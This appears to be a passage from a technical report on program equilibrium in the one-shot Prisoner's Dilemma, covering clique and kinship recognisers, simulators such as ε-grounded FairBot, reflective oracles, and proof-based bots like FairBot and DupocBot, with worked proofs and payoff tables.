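Suppose we add a line that does nothing to the end of CliqueBot and call the result z. The extra line doesn't change the text that the program reconstructs, so z still compares its opponent with the original CliqueBot. It therefore takes the same action as CliqueBot against every opponent. When the two meet, z cooperates because its opponent is the original CliqueBot, but CliqueBot defects because z has an extra line.

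Nakayama proves that every program that cooperates only with its exact copies defects against some program that cooperates with it. Any other program that computes the same function is an example, because it cooperates with the original but isn't an exact copy. Nakayama calls programs like z self-sacrificing. They also defect against their own copies, since CliqueBot defects against z and z does whatever CliqueBot does.

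In a later paper, *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Nakayama works out the payoffs when these programs meet CooperateBot, DefectBot and one another. The row player receives:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **z** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

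CliqueBot and z take the same actions against all four opponents, but their payoffs differ because CliqueBot cooperates with itself and defects against z. CliqueBot is unexploitable, but it exploits z, which cooperates with it. So whether a program is unexploitable depends on its text as well as on the function it computes.

Nakayama uses the table to ask which of these programs could persist in an evolving population. Of the four, only CliqueBot is evolutionarily stable, which roughly means that a few newcomers of another kind cannot spread once everyone plays it. In a population of CliqueBots, any other program gets at most 1 per game, while CliqueBots get 3 from each other. But in a population of z, a new CliqueBot gets 4 per game, while the others get 1 among themselves. Nakayama concludes that this kind of altruism would die out. But it would keep reappearing if people copied CliqueBot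 carelessly, because one stray line is enough to produce it.

Programs like z differ from CliqueBots written independently by two programmers. Each of those CliqueBots cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, so the two compute different functions and defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such CliqueBots to an all-out war between incompatible cliques.

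### Why computing the same function cannot be the test

CliqueBot could avoid exploiting z if it cooperated with every program that computes the same function as itself. This rule would be safe because if U cooperates with its own copies and P computes the same function as U, then P(U) = U(U) = C, so P cooperates with U.

But no program can apply this rule. Levine and Szentes's *Can A Turing Player Identify Itself?* (2006) shows that no program can decide whether two Turing machines compute the same function, and explains why this matters for theories of repeated play and evolution. If one of the two programs is fixed, as U is here, this follows from Rice's theorem. Nakayama adds that no program can even list all the programs that compute a given function.

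The difficulty is that two programs may agree on every opponent tried so far and disagree on the next. Let M be any computation, and consider this variant of CliqueBot:

```
def late_M(opponent):
    run M for as many steps as opponent has characters
    if M has halted:
        return the opposite of CliqueBot(opponent)
    else:
        return CliqueBot(opponent)
```

If M runs forever, late_M always does the same as CliqueBot. If M halts after n steps, late_M does the opposite of CliqueBot against every opponent with at least n characters. A test for whether a program computes the same function as CliqueBot would therefore solve the halting problem. Requiring all opponents to halt would not make such a test possible, because late_M halts on every input whether or not M does.

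### Kinship by idle instructions

Nakayama's remedy is to recognise only some of the programs that compute the same function, chosen so that a program can check for them. The method starts from a finite set of idle instructions that have no influence on the rest of a program. A program's descendants are made by adding any number of these instructions to its end, and they all compute the same function as the original. With two idle instructions, each program has 2ⁿ descendants with exactly n added instructions, and so infinitely many in total.

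Two programs are kin if they are both descendants of the same program, where a program also counts as a descendant of itself. To decide whether they are kin, Nakayama searches for a common ancestor. In Nakayama's numbering of programs, adding instructions never gives a program a lower number, so the search can stop at the smaller of the two programs' numbers. In practice it is enough to remove the idle instructions from the end of both texts and compare what remains. With a single idle instruction, `skip`, a kinship recogniser looks like this:

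```
def strip(text):
    while the last line of text is "skip":
        remove the last line
    return text

def KinBot(opponent):
    if strip(opponent) = strip(text of KinBot):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Suppose one player submits KinBot and the other submits KinBot with three `skip` lines at the end. KinBot removes the three lines, finds its own text, and cooperates. The longer program still reconstructs the text of the shorter one, as z did, but it cooperates too, because both texts are the same once the final `skip` lines are removed. The same holds for any two members of the family, and KinBot is unexploitable because all its kin cooperate with it.

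The recursion theorem would let us replace kinship with any other relation that a program can check, but Nakayama points out in the later paper that cooperation then need not be mutual. For example, a program that cooperates with every opponent shorter than a hundred lines also cooperates with DefectBot. Kinship avoids this problem because kin always compute the same function.

Kinship recognisers from different families defect against each other. If a second programmer writes KinBot with different variable names, the two texts still differ without their `skip` lines, so each program defects, as separately written CliqueBots do.

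A family also leaves out programs that do exactly what its members do. Adding the `skip` line at the beginning of KinBot instead of the end gives a program z' that computes the same function as KinBot but is not kin to it. z' therefore cooperates with every member of KinBot's family, but they all defect against it. Nakayama shows that such a program exists for every kinship recogniser. The family cannot consist of exactly the programs that compute the same function as the recogniser, because a program can decide which programs are in the family, but no program can decide which ones compute that function.

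We could enlarge the family by also ignoring `skip` lines elsewhere, comments and the names of variables. *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a program meant to ignore irrelevant details of this sort, using a proof checker. But some omissions always remain. Let U be any total, unexploitable program that cooperates with its own copies, whatever method it uses, and consider:

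```
def Twin_U(opponent):
    if U(text of Twin_U) = C:
        return D
    else:
        return U(opponent)
```

U must defect against Twin_U to avoid being exploited, just as it must defect against the constant contrarian K_U. Twin_U then does the same as U against every opponent, so it cooperates with U, because U cooperates with itself. Every safe program that cooperates with itself therefore defects against some program that cooperates with it and computes the same function. Twin_U cooperates with exactly the programs U cooperates with, so it does not invite exploitation by cooperating with everyone, as K_U arguably does.

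A self-sacrificing program of this kind exists for every equivalence relation that a program can decide, provided that all kin compute the same function, as they do in Nakayama's construction. Nakayama claims this without the proviso, which is too strong. If the relation counts all programs as kin, the recogniser always cooperates, and there are no programs outside the family for it to omit.

### Can a program decide which programs are kinship recognisers?

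Nakayama next considers cooperation between families. A fixed kinship relation has infinitely many kinship recognisers, which belong to many different families. Nakayama states in Proposition 3 that no program can decide which programs are kinship recognisers for that relation.

Nakayama derives this from Rice's theorem, but the theorem does not apply directly, because whether a program is a kinship recogniser does not depend only on the function it computes. Nakayama's result about self-sacrificing programs provides a counterexample, in which KinBot and z' compute the same function but only KinBot is a kinship recogniser. A kinship recogniser must cooperate with its kin, including its exact copies, and z' defects against its copies.

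A short proof of Rice's theorem in the lecture notes *Recursion Theory; More Advanced Topics* shows where the argument fails. Given a supposed decider for some property, the proof uses the recursion theorem to find two programs that compute the same function, only one of which has the property. This is a contradiction if the property depends only on the function a program computes, but not for kinship recognisers, since KinBot and z' are already such a pair.

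The proposition is nevertheless true, and the recursion theorem gives a direct proof. Suppose that a total program `is_recogniser` could decide which programs are kinship recognisers. Then write:

```
def Q(opponent):
    if is_recogniser(text of Q) = "yes":
        return D
    else if opponent is kin to Q:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

If `is_recogniser` returns "yes" for Q, then Q defects against everyone, including its own copies, so it is not a kinship recogniser. If `is_recogniser` returns "no", Q cooperates with exactly its kin, so it is a kinship recogniser. The answer is wrong in both cases. The proof works for any decidable relation in which each program is kin to itself. Fenner proves several other results of this kind by the same method.

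Nakayama also claims that deciding which programs are kinship recognisers is far harder than the halting problem, because no program can list either the recognisers or the non-recognisers. The theorems Nakayama cites for this also concern properties of functions, so they need a similar repair. Even if no program can list either set, it doesn't follow that the problem is harder than the halting problem. For example, among all questions of the forms "does M halt?" and "does M run forever?", no program can list either the ones whose answer is yes or the ones whose answer is no, but a correct halting test would be enough to answer them all.

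The claim itself survives. Let M be any program that takes a text as input, and write:

```
def Q_M(opponent):
    run M on opponent
    if opponent is kin to Q_M:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Q_M is a kinship recogniser exactly when M halts on every input. Fenner gives a version of the recursion theorem that lets a program construct the text of Q_M from the text of M. So anyone who could decide which programs are kinship recognisers could also decide which programs halt on every input. That problem is strictly harder than the halting problem, because a program could not solve it even if it could call a correct halting test any number of times.

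The extra difficulty comes from programs that may run forever. Suppose we know that a program always halts with C or D. If it is not a kinship recogniser, it takes a wrong action against some opponent, and we can find that opponent by trying them all in turn. We could use a halting test to determine whether this search ends, so for these programs the question is no harder than the halting problem.

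Whether a program is a kinship recogniser is still undecidable, even if the decider may run forever on programs that do not always halt. We can show this by adapting a method that Fenner uses for a different problem. Let Q be a program that runs the decider on Q's own text for as many steps as the opponent has characters. If the decider returns "yes" within those steps, Q does the opposite of what a kinship recogniser would do. Otherwise, Q does what a kinship recogniser would do. Q always halts, so the decider must answer correctly about it, but it cannot. If the decider returns "yes", Q takes the wrong action against every sufficiently long opponent, so it is not a kinship recogniser. If the decider returns "no" or never answers, Q is a kinship recogniser.

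Nakayama presents Proposition 3 as the obstacle to cooperation between families, and suggests that with a decider we could write a program that cooperates whenever both it and its opponent are kinship recognisers. But such a program would always defect. If it were a kinship recogniser, it would cooperate with recognisers from other families, which no kinship recogniser does. So it is not a kinship recogniser, and its condition for cooperating is never met.

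Dropping the requirement that the program itself be a recogniser would not help either. The program would then cooperate with kinship recognisers of every family but be kin to none of them, because any program kin to a kinship recogniser is also a kinship recogniser. They would all defect against it, and its player would get 0 each time.

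## A program that runs its opponent and copies the result

Kinship recognisers compare texts, so renaming one variable is enough to turn cooperation into defection. A program can ignore such details if it runs its opponent and copies the result. The simplest program of this kind is the simulator S:

```
def S(opponent):
    return opponent(text of S)
```

S copies its opponent's result, so S(P) = P(S) for every opponent P that halts. Like Rubinstein's machine for the stag hunt, S meets the matching condition against every opponent as long as running forever counts as defecting. It does so even against the contrarian K, because S and K run each other forever. The impossibility proof does not apply to S because S is not total.

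When S meets its own copy, each runs the other, and neither ever outputs an action. Both count as defecting, so both players get 1. The matching condition permits any action against a copy, but the players clearly miss a chance for mutual cooperation. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes Binmore's remark about this difficulty, that a universal Turing machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game.

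If both players submit S at once, they are not even in equilibrium, because either could submit CooperateBot instead and get 3. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, interviewed by Filan (2026) in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, points out that S would work well if one player submitted it first and the other then chose a reply. The second player would get 3 with a program that cooperates with S and at most 1 with any other.

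Other programs get into the same loop. One such program runs its opponent to the end, ignores the result and cooperates. It would cooperate with any opponent whose run ended, but it never finishes running S.

### A limit of 1,000 steps

A step limit makes the simulator total, but its author then has to choose what it does when the limit runs out. Here is the version that defects:

```
def S_D(opponent):
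    run opponent on text of S_D for up to 1000 steps
    if opponent has returned an action:
        return that action
    else:
        return D
```

Let S_C be the same program with C in the last line and its own text in the first. Each program reaches the limit when it plays its own copy, so it cuts the simulation short and returns its default. Suppose instead that S_D finished within 1,000 steps when given its own text. It would have run a complete copy of itself and taken further steps, so its run would be longer than itself, which is impossible. The same argument works for S_C and for any other limit.

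The table shows how the two programs fare, with the simulator's action listed first. The program `count`, from the beginning of this report, loops a thousand times and then cooperates, which takes more than 1,000 steps.

| Opponent | S_D | S_C |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| `count` | D, C: omitted cooperator | C, C |
| Waits 1,001 steps, then defects | D, D | C, D: exploiter |
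| Its own copy | D, D: missed mutual cooperation | C, C |

S_D cooperates only if it runs its opponent and the opponent cooperates, so no deterministic opponent can exploit it. S_C defects only if it runs its opponent and the opponent defects, so it cooperates with every deterministic program that cooperates with it. Raising the step limit to a million would let S_D cooperate with `count`, but S_D would still defect against its own copy. A higher limit would also help S_C little, because anyone writing an exploiter can read the limit in S_C's code and make the exploiter run one step past it before defecting.

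If S_D and S_C meet, both run out of steps and play their defaults, so S_D exploits S_C. (They differ only by swapping C and D, so the result about such swaps also implies that they act differently.) If one of two simulators has a much higher step limit than the other, it can simulate the other until the other runs out of steps. It then copies the other's default, so the program with the lower limit determines what both do.

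Critch and colleagues describe the same choice for programs that search for proofs. CupodBot, which cooperates by default, cooperates with DefectBot if its proofs are limited to ten characters, but defects if the limit is a billion. Any program that has to stop computing at some point needs a default action for when it has reached no conclusion.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, makes a similar point with BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for one second and defects if there is no answer by then. The post's author concludes that any program with limited resources may fail to recognise a cooperator, whatever method it uses. A comment on the post suggests giving each program a budget of computation, which the commenter calls gas, and letting it pass part of this budget on to the programs it runs. In the simplest version, each simulation costs one unit, and a simulator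 with nothing left cooperates:

```
def GasBot(opponent, gas):
    if gas = 0:
        return C
    else:
        return opponent(text of GasBot, gas - 1)
```

When two GasBots start with 1,000 units each, the last simulation in the chain returns C, and each program above it copies that result. GasBot therefore cooperates with itself, and it defects against DefectBot. It may still never halt, because an opponent can loop forever without running anyone, but charging for every step of computation would stop such loops. A more serious weakness is that the opponent can also read the budget. A program that defects when it has exactly 1,000 units and cooperates when it has fewer will cooperate whenever GasBot runs it and defect in the real game. To prevent this, a simulator must end the chain without revealing to a program whether it is in the real game.

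### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends the chain by chance. The program, which Oesterheld calls ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates immediately with some small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result:

```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return opponent(text of GroundedFairBot)
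```

When two of these programs meet, each one runs the other, which may run the first again, and so on. Each new run stops immediately with probability ε, so the first n runs all continue with probability (1−ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The chain therefore ends with probability 1. For ε = 0.1, a program starts nine further runs on average, and fewer than 1% of chains have more than 44. The last run returns C and all the others copy it, so the two programs always cooperate.

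To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose that one player submits some other program, which cooperates with the bot with probability q. The bot cooperates with probability p = ε + (1−ε)q, because it either cooperates immediately or copies a fresh run of its opponent. With the payoffs used here, a player gets 3 if the opponent cooperates, plus 1 for defecting. The other program's player therefore expects

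3p + (1−q) = 1 + 3ε + (2−3ε)q.

A program that always defects has q = 0 and earns 1 + 3ε, which is 1.3 for ε = 0.1. If ε is less than 2/3, the expected payoff rises with q to a maximum of 3 at q = 1, so neither player gains by switching. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, observes that the two players may choose different values of ε, and that one of them may choose zero. The plain simulator S therefore cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot, as do several programs that search for proofs.

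Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The program acts as tit for tat does in the first round when it cooperates immediately, and as it does in a later round when it copies a simulation. Other strategies for repeated games can be turned into programs this way if they react only to the opponent's last move. The resulting programs have the same weaknesses as the strategies. Tit for tat loses a little to a player who always defects, because it cooperates in the first round, and the program likewise loses to DefectBot with probability ε.

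A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chains longer. If ε = 0.0001, a program that meets its copy starts about 10,000 further runs on average. S_D's limit of 1,000 steps allows at most 1,000 chances to stop, so it defects against the bot in at least nine plays out of ten. Filan finds these repeated runs wasteful. Oesterheld replies that a compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the length of the chain at random instead of carrying out the runs.

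It is also hard to make the program more selective. One might want it to defect against CooperateBot, for example, and to do that it would have to find out what its opponent does against a defector as well. Running two simulations can prevent the process from ending. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, work this out for a program that stops with probability ε and otherwise runs two more copies of itself. If h is the probability that the whole process ends, then

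h = ε + (1−ε)h²,

because both copies have to finish. The solutions are 1 and ε/(1−ε), and for ε below 1/2 the smaller one is correct. With ε = 0.1, the process ends only one time in nine.

Oesterheld also doubts that defecting against CooperateBot is always wise. The other player may have drawn a program at random from a list that starts with CooperateBot, where each later program cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before it. A program that defects against CooperateBot then gains 1 if CooperateBot is drawn, but loses the cooperation of the next program on the list if that one is drawn. This argument applies only if whoever wrote the opponent was thinking strategically, and, as Filan objects, most things that behave like CooperateBot had no such author.

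### The contrarian against a randomising program

The contrarian K runs its opponent on K's own text and returns the other action. Against ε-grounded FairBot it also acts at random, because its action depends on a random run of the bot. Let a be the probability that the bot cooperates with K, and b the probability that K cooperates with the bot. Then

a = ε + (1−ε)b and b = 1 − a.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a = 1/(2−ε). For ε = 0.1, the bot cooperates with probability 0.526 and K with probability 0.474. The chain of runs also shows why the bot cooperates more than half the time. The innermost run of the bot returns C, and each K on the way back up reverses the result, so the bot cooperates if the number of reversals is even. An even number is slightly more likely than an odd one because the chain may stop before the first reversal.

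The two probabilities differ by only 0.053. For any opponent, the difference is ε(1−b), which is at most ε, so the bot nearly meets a probabilistic version of the matching condition, even against the contrarian.

But the players' payoffs depend on what their programs actually do. The bot's run and K's run use separate random numbers, so the two actions are independent:

| Bot | K | Probability for ε = 0.1 |
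|---|---|---|
| C | C | 0.249 |
| C | D | 0.277 |
| D | C | 0.224 |
| D | D | 0.249 |

K exploits the bot in about 28 percent of plays, and the bot defects while K cooperates in another 22 percent. Their actions therefore match only about half the time, roughly as often as two coin tosses would. A smaller ε brings the two probabilities closer together but does not prevent these mismatches. As ε approaches zero, both approach 1/2 and the rate of exploitation approaches 25 percent. K's player still has no reason to submit it, since K earns 2.11 on average and a cooperator would earn 3.

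Matching the probabilities is also possible only because the bot may run forever. Suppose that a randomising program U halted with probability 1 against every opponent and came within 0.1 of its opponent's probability of cooperating. Against wait_M, which runs the computation M and then cooperates, U would cooperate with probability at least 0.9 if M halts and at most 0.1 if it doesn't. We could tell which by working through U's possible random numbers until we had covered, say, 99 percent of the cases. This would solve the halting problem, so no such U exists. Randomness lets the simulator escape loops in which two programs run each other, but it doesn't help determine whether an unrelated computation will halt.

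### Shared randomness

If the bot's trouble with K comes from independent draws, one might hope to cure it by giving both programs the same random numbers. Cooper and colleagues study games in which each program receives a shared random sequence and a private one. A simple two-player version of their program looks like this, where r is the shared sequence:

```
def SharedBot(opponent, r):
    if the first number in r is below ε:
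        return C
    else:
        return opponent(text of SharedBot,
                        r without its first number)
```

Each simulation receives a sequence with one more number removed, so two SharedBots stop when they reach the first number below ε. A simulated program has no way to compute how many numbers were already removed, much like a player in a repeated game who doesn't know which round will be the last. The trick that defeats GasBot therefore fails here.

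Against the contrarian K, however, shared randomness makes matters worse, because K can run SharedBot on the same complete sequence r that SharedBot receives in the real game. K can therefore compute SharedBot's action and always return the opposite. For ε = 0.1, SharedBot cooperates as often as before, but K exploits it in 53 percent of plays. In the other 47 percent, K is an omitted cooperator, cooperating while SharedBot defects. Once the random numbers are fixed, both programs are deterministic, so the original impossibility argument applies. Average payoffs stay the same because each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the opponent's action and one that depends on its own.

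SharedBot could pass on the whole sequence instead of removing a number. It would then always match an opponent that cooperates whenever the first number is below 1/2. But two SharedBots would read the same first number at every level, and if that number was ε or more, they would run each other forever.

Shared randomness does make cooperation possible among three or more players. A program may then have to run several opponents, and with independent draws the simulations can multiply without end. If all the programs work through the same random sequence, every branch stops at the same number. For small ε, the average running time is still infinite because the number of simulations grows so fast with the length of the chain. But most of these simulations are duplicates, and Cooper and colleagues show that the average becomes finite if the program stores their results.

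Cooper and colleagues' main theorem is that, with shared randomness, programs of this kind can support in equilibrium any achievable average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Without shared randomness, they cannot always do so. In the paper's example, three pirates with 30 gold pieces get 10 each if they all cooperate, and a pirate who defects alone gets 14. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector. The other two therefore have to punish a defector together. When the programs draw their random numbers independently, one may detect a defection that the other misses. A pirate who defects at random in three quarters of plays can then average more than 10, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, there is only one opponent to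 punish, and ε-grounded FairBot supports mutual cooperation without shared randomness.

The programs that Cooper and colleagues use also have to deal with opponents that randomise privately. While running an opponent, they check whether it reads its private random numbers at all, which is easy to observe. They don't check whether the opponent's action depends on those numbers, because by Rice's theorem no program can always determine this.

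### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues start from the same loop, in which two programs run each other, and remove the need for simulation by adding an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Both programs may ask the same oracle whether another program returns a given result with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

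This last rule prevents a contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong. But if it answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 half the time, and the rule allows both answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that there is an oracle that satisfies these rules for all such questions at once, which they call a reflective oracle.

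With its help, we can write a copier that always stops:

```
def OracleBot(opponent):
    if oracle("does opponent(text of OracleBot) return C
               with probability greater than 1/2?") = yes:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

OracleBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. A contrarian program asks the oracle the same question about OracleBot and does the opposite. If the contrarian cooperated with probability above 1/2, OracleBot would always cooperate, and the contrarian would then always defect. A probability below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. So each must cooperate with probability exactly 1/2, the value that ε-grounded FairBot approaches as ε shrinks. The oracle's answers to different calls are independent, so the two actions still differ half the time.

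OracleBot may cooperate with its own copy with probability 0, 1/2 or 1. All three are consistent, and the choice of oracle determines which one occurs. They are the three Nash equilibria of the stag hunt described earlier, where cooperating is the better action if the other player cooperates with probability above 1/2. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who use a reflective oracle to choose their best action always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle. Two ε-grounded FairBots can only cooperate with probability 1, since a = 1 is the only solution to a = ε + (1−ε)a.

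The oracle's rules cover only programs that halt with probability 1. If M never halts, the oracle may return either answer about wait_M, so OracleBot may cooperate with a program that counts as defecting. No ordinary program can replace the oracle, because a contrarian could work out how likely each of the replacement's answers was and then make the likelier one wrong. But a program can approximate one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build players who can learn to predict one another, and shows that their strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that get ever closer to the right probabilities, although it may never be able to tell how close they are.

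## A program that searches for a proof of cooperation

Two programs that simulate each other run forever, because neither can act until its simulation of the other ends. But we can prove what a program will do without running it. Suppose a program counts down to zero from a thousand-digit number and then cooperates. Although no computer could finish the count, a few lines of reasoning show that it ends and that the program returns C.

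FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, or PA, the standard axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for proof by induction. A number can encode a program or the record of a run, so PA can express statements such as "P returns C when given the text of Q". A program can check mechanically whether a text is a valid proof, so FairBot can go through all texts in turn:

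```
def FairBot(opponent):
    for every text, in order of length:
        if the text is a proof in PA that
                opponent(text of FairBot) = C:
            return C
```

FairBot has no line that returns D. If no proof exists, it searches forever, which counts as defecting. The results below assume that PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

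When FairBot meets its own copy, each looks for a proof that the other will find a proof. It seems that neither search could succeed, because each would need the other to succeed first. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do if their searches were very long but limited. All of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Critch and colleagues later asked about a hundred computer science students and faculty, and around 95 percent expected both programs to defect.

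In fact both cooperate. The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □A for the statement that PA proves A. Löb's theorem is:

If PA proves "□A implies A", then PA proves A.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "□A implies A" only if it can prove A, even though "□A implies A" only expresses trust in PA's proofs of A. If A is "0 = 1", then "□A implies A" amounts to the claim that PA does not prove 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. So if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1. Therefore PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

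To prove Löb's theorem, suppose that PA proves "□A implies A". Just as a program can use its own text, a statement of arithmetic can refer to itself. So there is a statement L equivalent to "if PA proves L, then A". PA can now carry out the following argument:

1. Suppose that PA proves L. Then PA also proves "□L implies A", because this is equivalent to L.
2. PA also proves □L, because it can check the proof of L.
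3. From these two results PA proves A. So □A is true, and by the assumption A is true as well.

The three steps show that if PA proves L, then A is true. L is equivalent to this statement, so PA has proved L. By the second step, PA then proves □L, and so it proves A.

Suppose two programmers write FairBot independently, and call their programs FairBot1 and FairBot2. Let A be the statement that FairBot1 cooperates with FairBot2, and B the statement that FairBot2 cooperates with FairBot1. If there is a proof of B, FairBot1 will find it and cooperate, so □B implies A. Likewise, □A implies B. Suppose that PA proves "A and B". Then it proves each part, both searches succeed, and A and B are both true. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that □(A and B) implies (A and B). By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both programs therefore find the proofs they search for and return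 C.

The argument relies only on what each program does when its search succeeds, so the two programs can cooperate even if their texts use different variable names or programming languages. CliqueBot and KinBot would both fail to cooperate across such differences. Barasz and colleagues add that the two FairBots need not use the same axioms.

The forum post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes the statement "FairBot cooperates with itself" as a Henkin sentence, which is true exactly if it is provable. Löb's original paper showed that all such sentences are provable.

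### A search that may run forever

FairBot meets the matching condition against every program, as long as running forever counts as defecting. There are two directions to check.

Suppose first that P cooperates with FairBot. Then P, given the text of FairBot, halts with C after finitely many steps. We can write out the state of the run after each step, and PA can verify that each state follows from the one before. The result may be very long, but it is a proof in PA that P cooperates with FairBot. FairBot goes through all texts, so it eventually reaches such a proof and cooperates.

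Now suppose FairBot cooperates with P. Then it has found a proof in PA that P cooperates with it, and PA is sound, so P does cooperate.

FairBot therefore cooperates with exactly those programs that cooperate with it, which makes it a universal conditional cooperator. Unlike the simulator, it also cooperates with its own copies. It cooperates with the simulator too, because the simulator copies whatever FairBot does, so a proof that the simulator cooperates would again make its own conclusion true. The impossibility theorem therefore rules out only a universal conditional cooperator that always answers.

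FairBot searches forever for a proof that does not exist when its opponent defects, even if the opponent is as simple as the two-line DefectBot. We can improve FairBot by having it also run its opponent during the search and return D if the opponent does. The improved program still cooperates with its own copy. One copy could return D only after the other returned D in a shorter run, which would require the first to return D in a still shorter run, and so on. Run lengths cannot decrease forever, so neither copy ever returns D, and the argument from Löb's theorem applies as before. The improved program halts against every opponent that halts and runs forever against every opponent that runs forever.

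FairBot runs forever against some opponents, including the contrarian K. K runs FairBot on K's own text and returns the opposite action. If FairBot found a proof that K cooperates, FairBot would return C and K would defect, so PA would have proved something false. No such proof therefore exists. FairBot never stops searching, K never finishes running FairBot, and both count as defecting. Having FairBot run its opponent during the search doesn't help, because K never returns D either. No universal conditional cooperator can avoid running forever against K, because if it returned an action, K would return the opposite one.

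FairBot also responds correctly to the program wait_M, which carries out a computation M and then cooperates. If M halts, FairBot eventually finds a proof of this and cooperates. If M runs forever, so do wait_M and FairBot.

A deadline would keep FairBot from searching forever, but it would also make FairBot total, so the impossibility theorem would apply again. This is true even if FairBot computes the deadline from its opponent's text. If FairBot returns D at the deadline, K becomes an omitted cooperator, and if it returns C, K becomes an exploiter.

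The organisers of the game might instead stop both programs after the same number of steps and count an unfinished program as defecting. K can then run out of time as well, since it needs slightly longer than FairBot. But FairBot would now defect against many simpler programs that cooperate with it. If it checks every text in order of length, it must check more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts before it reaches a proof a thousand symbols long. Within any time that people could wait, it might not even find a proof that CooperateBot cooperates.

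### Proofs of limited length

Instead of limiting the time, Critch limits the length of the proofs. Critch and colleagues call the resulting program DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation". It is the DupocBot described earlier:

```
def DupocBot_k(opponent):
    for every text of at most k symbols:
        if the text is a proof that
                opponent(text of DupocBot_k) = C:
            return C
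    return D
```

DupocBot always halts, because it searches only texts of at most k symbols, and there are finitely many of these. It is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.

If k is very small, two DupocBots miss mutual cooperation and defect against each other, because no useful proof is short enough. To show that they cooperate when k is large, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose the axioms prove, for every k, that the two programs cooperate if there is a proof with at most k symbols that they do. Then for every k above some threshold, there is such a proof.

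The proof fits within the limit when k is large enough, because the proof grows much more slowly than the limit. A single proof of fixed length covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular k requires writing that number down, which takes about log₂ k binary digits. Raising k from a million to a billion adds only about ten digits in each place where the number appears, but it allows the proof to be a thousand times longer.

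Critch's result also covers programs that are not copies of each other. Two such programs cooperate if each one provably cooperates whenever there is a proof within its limit that its opponent cooperates, and if each limit is large enough and grows fast enough with the length of the opponent's code. The two limits can differ.

The same theorem can lead to defection, even between programs that cooperate by default. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will defect. If two CupodBots find a proof that both will defect, they defect, which makes the proved statement true. Critch and colleagues show that such a proof exists for large k, so two CupodBots get 1 each, compared with 3 each for two DupocBots.

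Löb's theorem also makes a more careful rule fail, which Critch and colleagues call DIMCID: defect if there is a proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues show that for large k this program defects against every program, even CooperateBot, with which Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate. A proof that DIMCID defects also proves the conditional, because an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Finding the proof makes DIMCID defect, so the prediction again makes itself true, whatever the opponent does.

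#### Cooperation that takes too long to prove

Since DupocBot is total and unexploitable, it must defect against some programs that cooperate with it. One is its constant contrarian, which runs DupocBot, gets D as the result, and cooperates.

We can prove that the contrarian cooperates with DupocBot by writing out the contrarian's run. But that run includes DupocBot's check of every text of at most k symbols. With an alphabet of a hundred symbols, there are more than 100ᵏ such texts, so this proof is far longer than k symbols. Shorter proofs may exist, but none has k symbols or fewer, since DupocBot would have found it. A DupocBot with a high enough limit would cooperate with this contrarian, but it would fail to cooperate with its own contrarian.

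CupodBot is a less contrived example. As described earlier, it cooperates with a DupocBot that has the same limit k, which defects against it. Critch and colleagues had considered proving this by exchanging C and D, but objected that the letters would stay unchanged inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues met this objection with a proof system that adds to PA two constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the constants then turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length.

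The exchange shows only that the two programs act differently, but DupocBot is unexploitable, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates. This holds for every k, so any proof that CupodBot cooperates takes more than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues checked the result in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Their Lean code is about 159,000 lines long, was mostly written by AI agents, and adds no axioms to Lean's standard ones.

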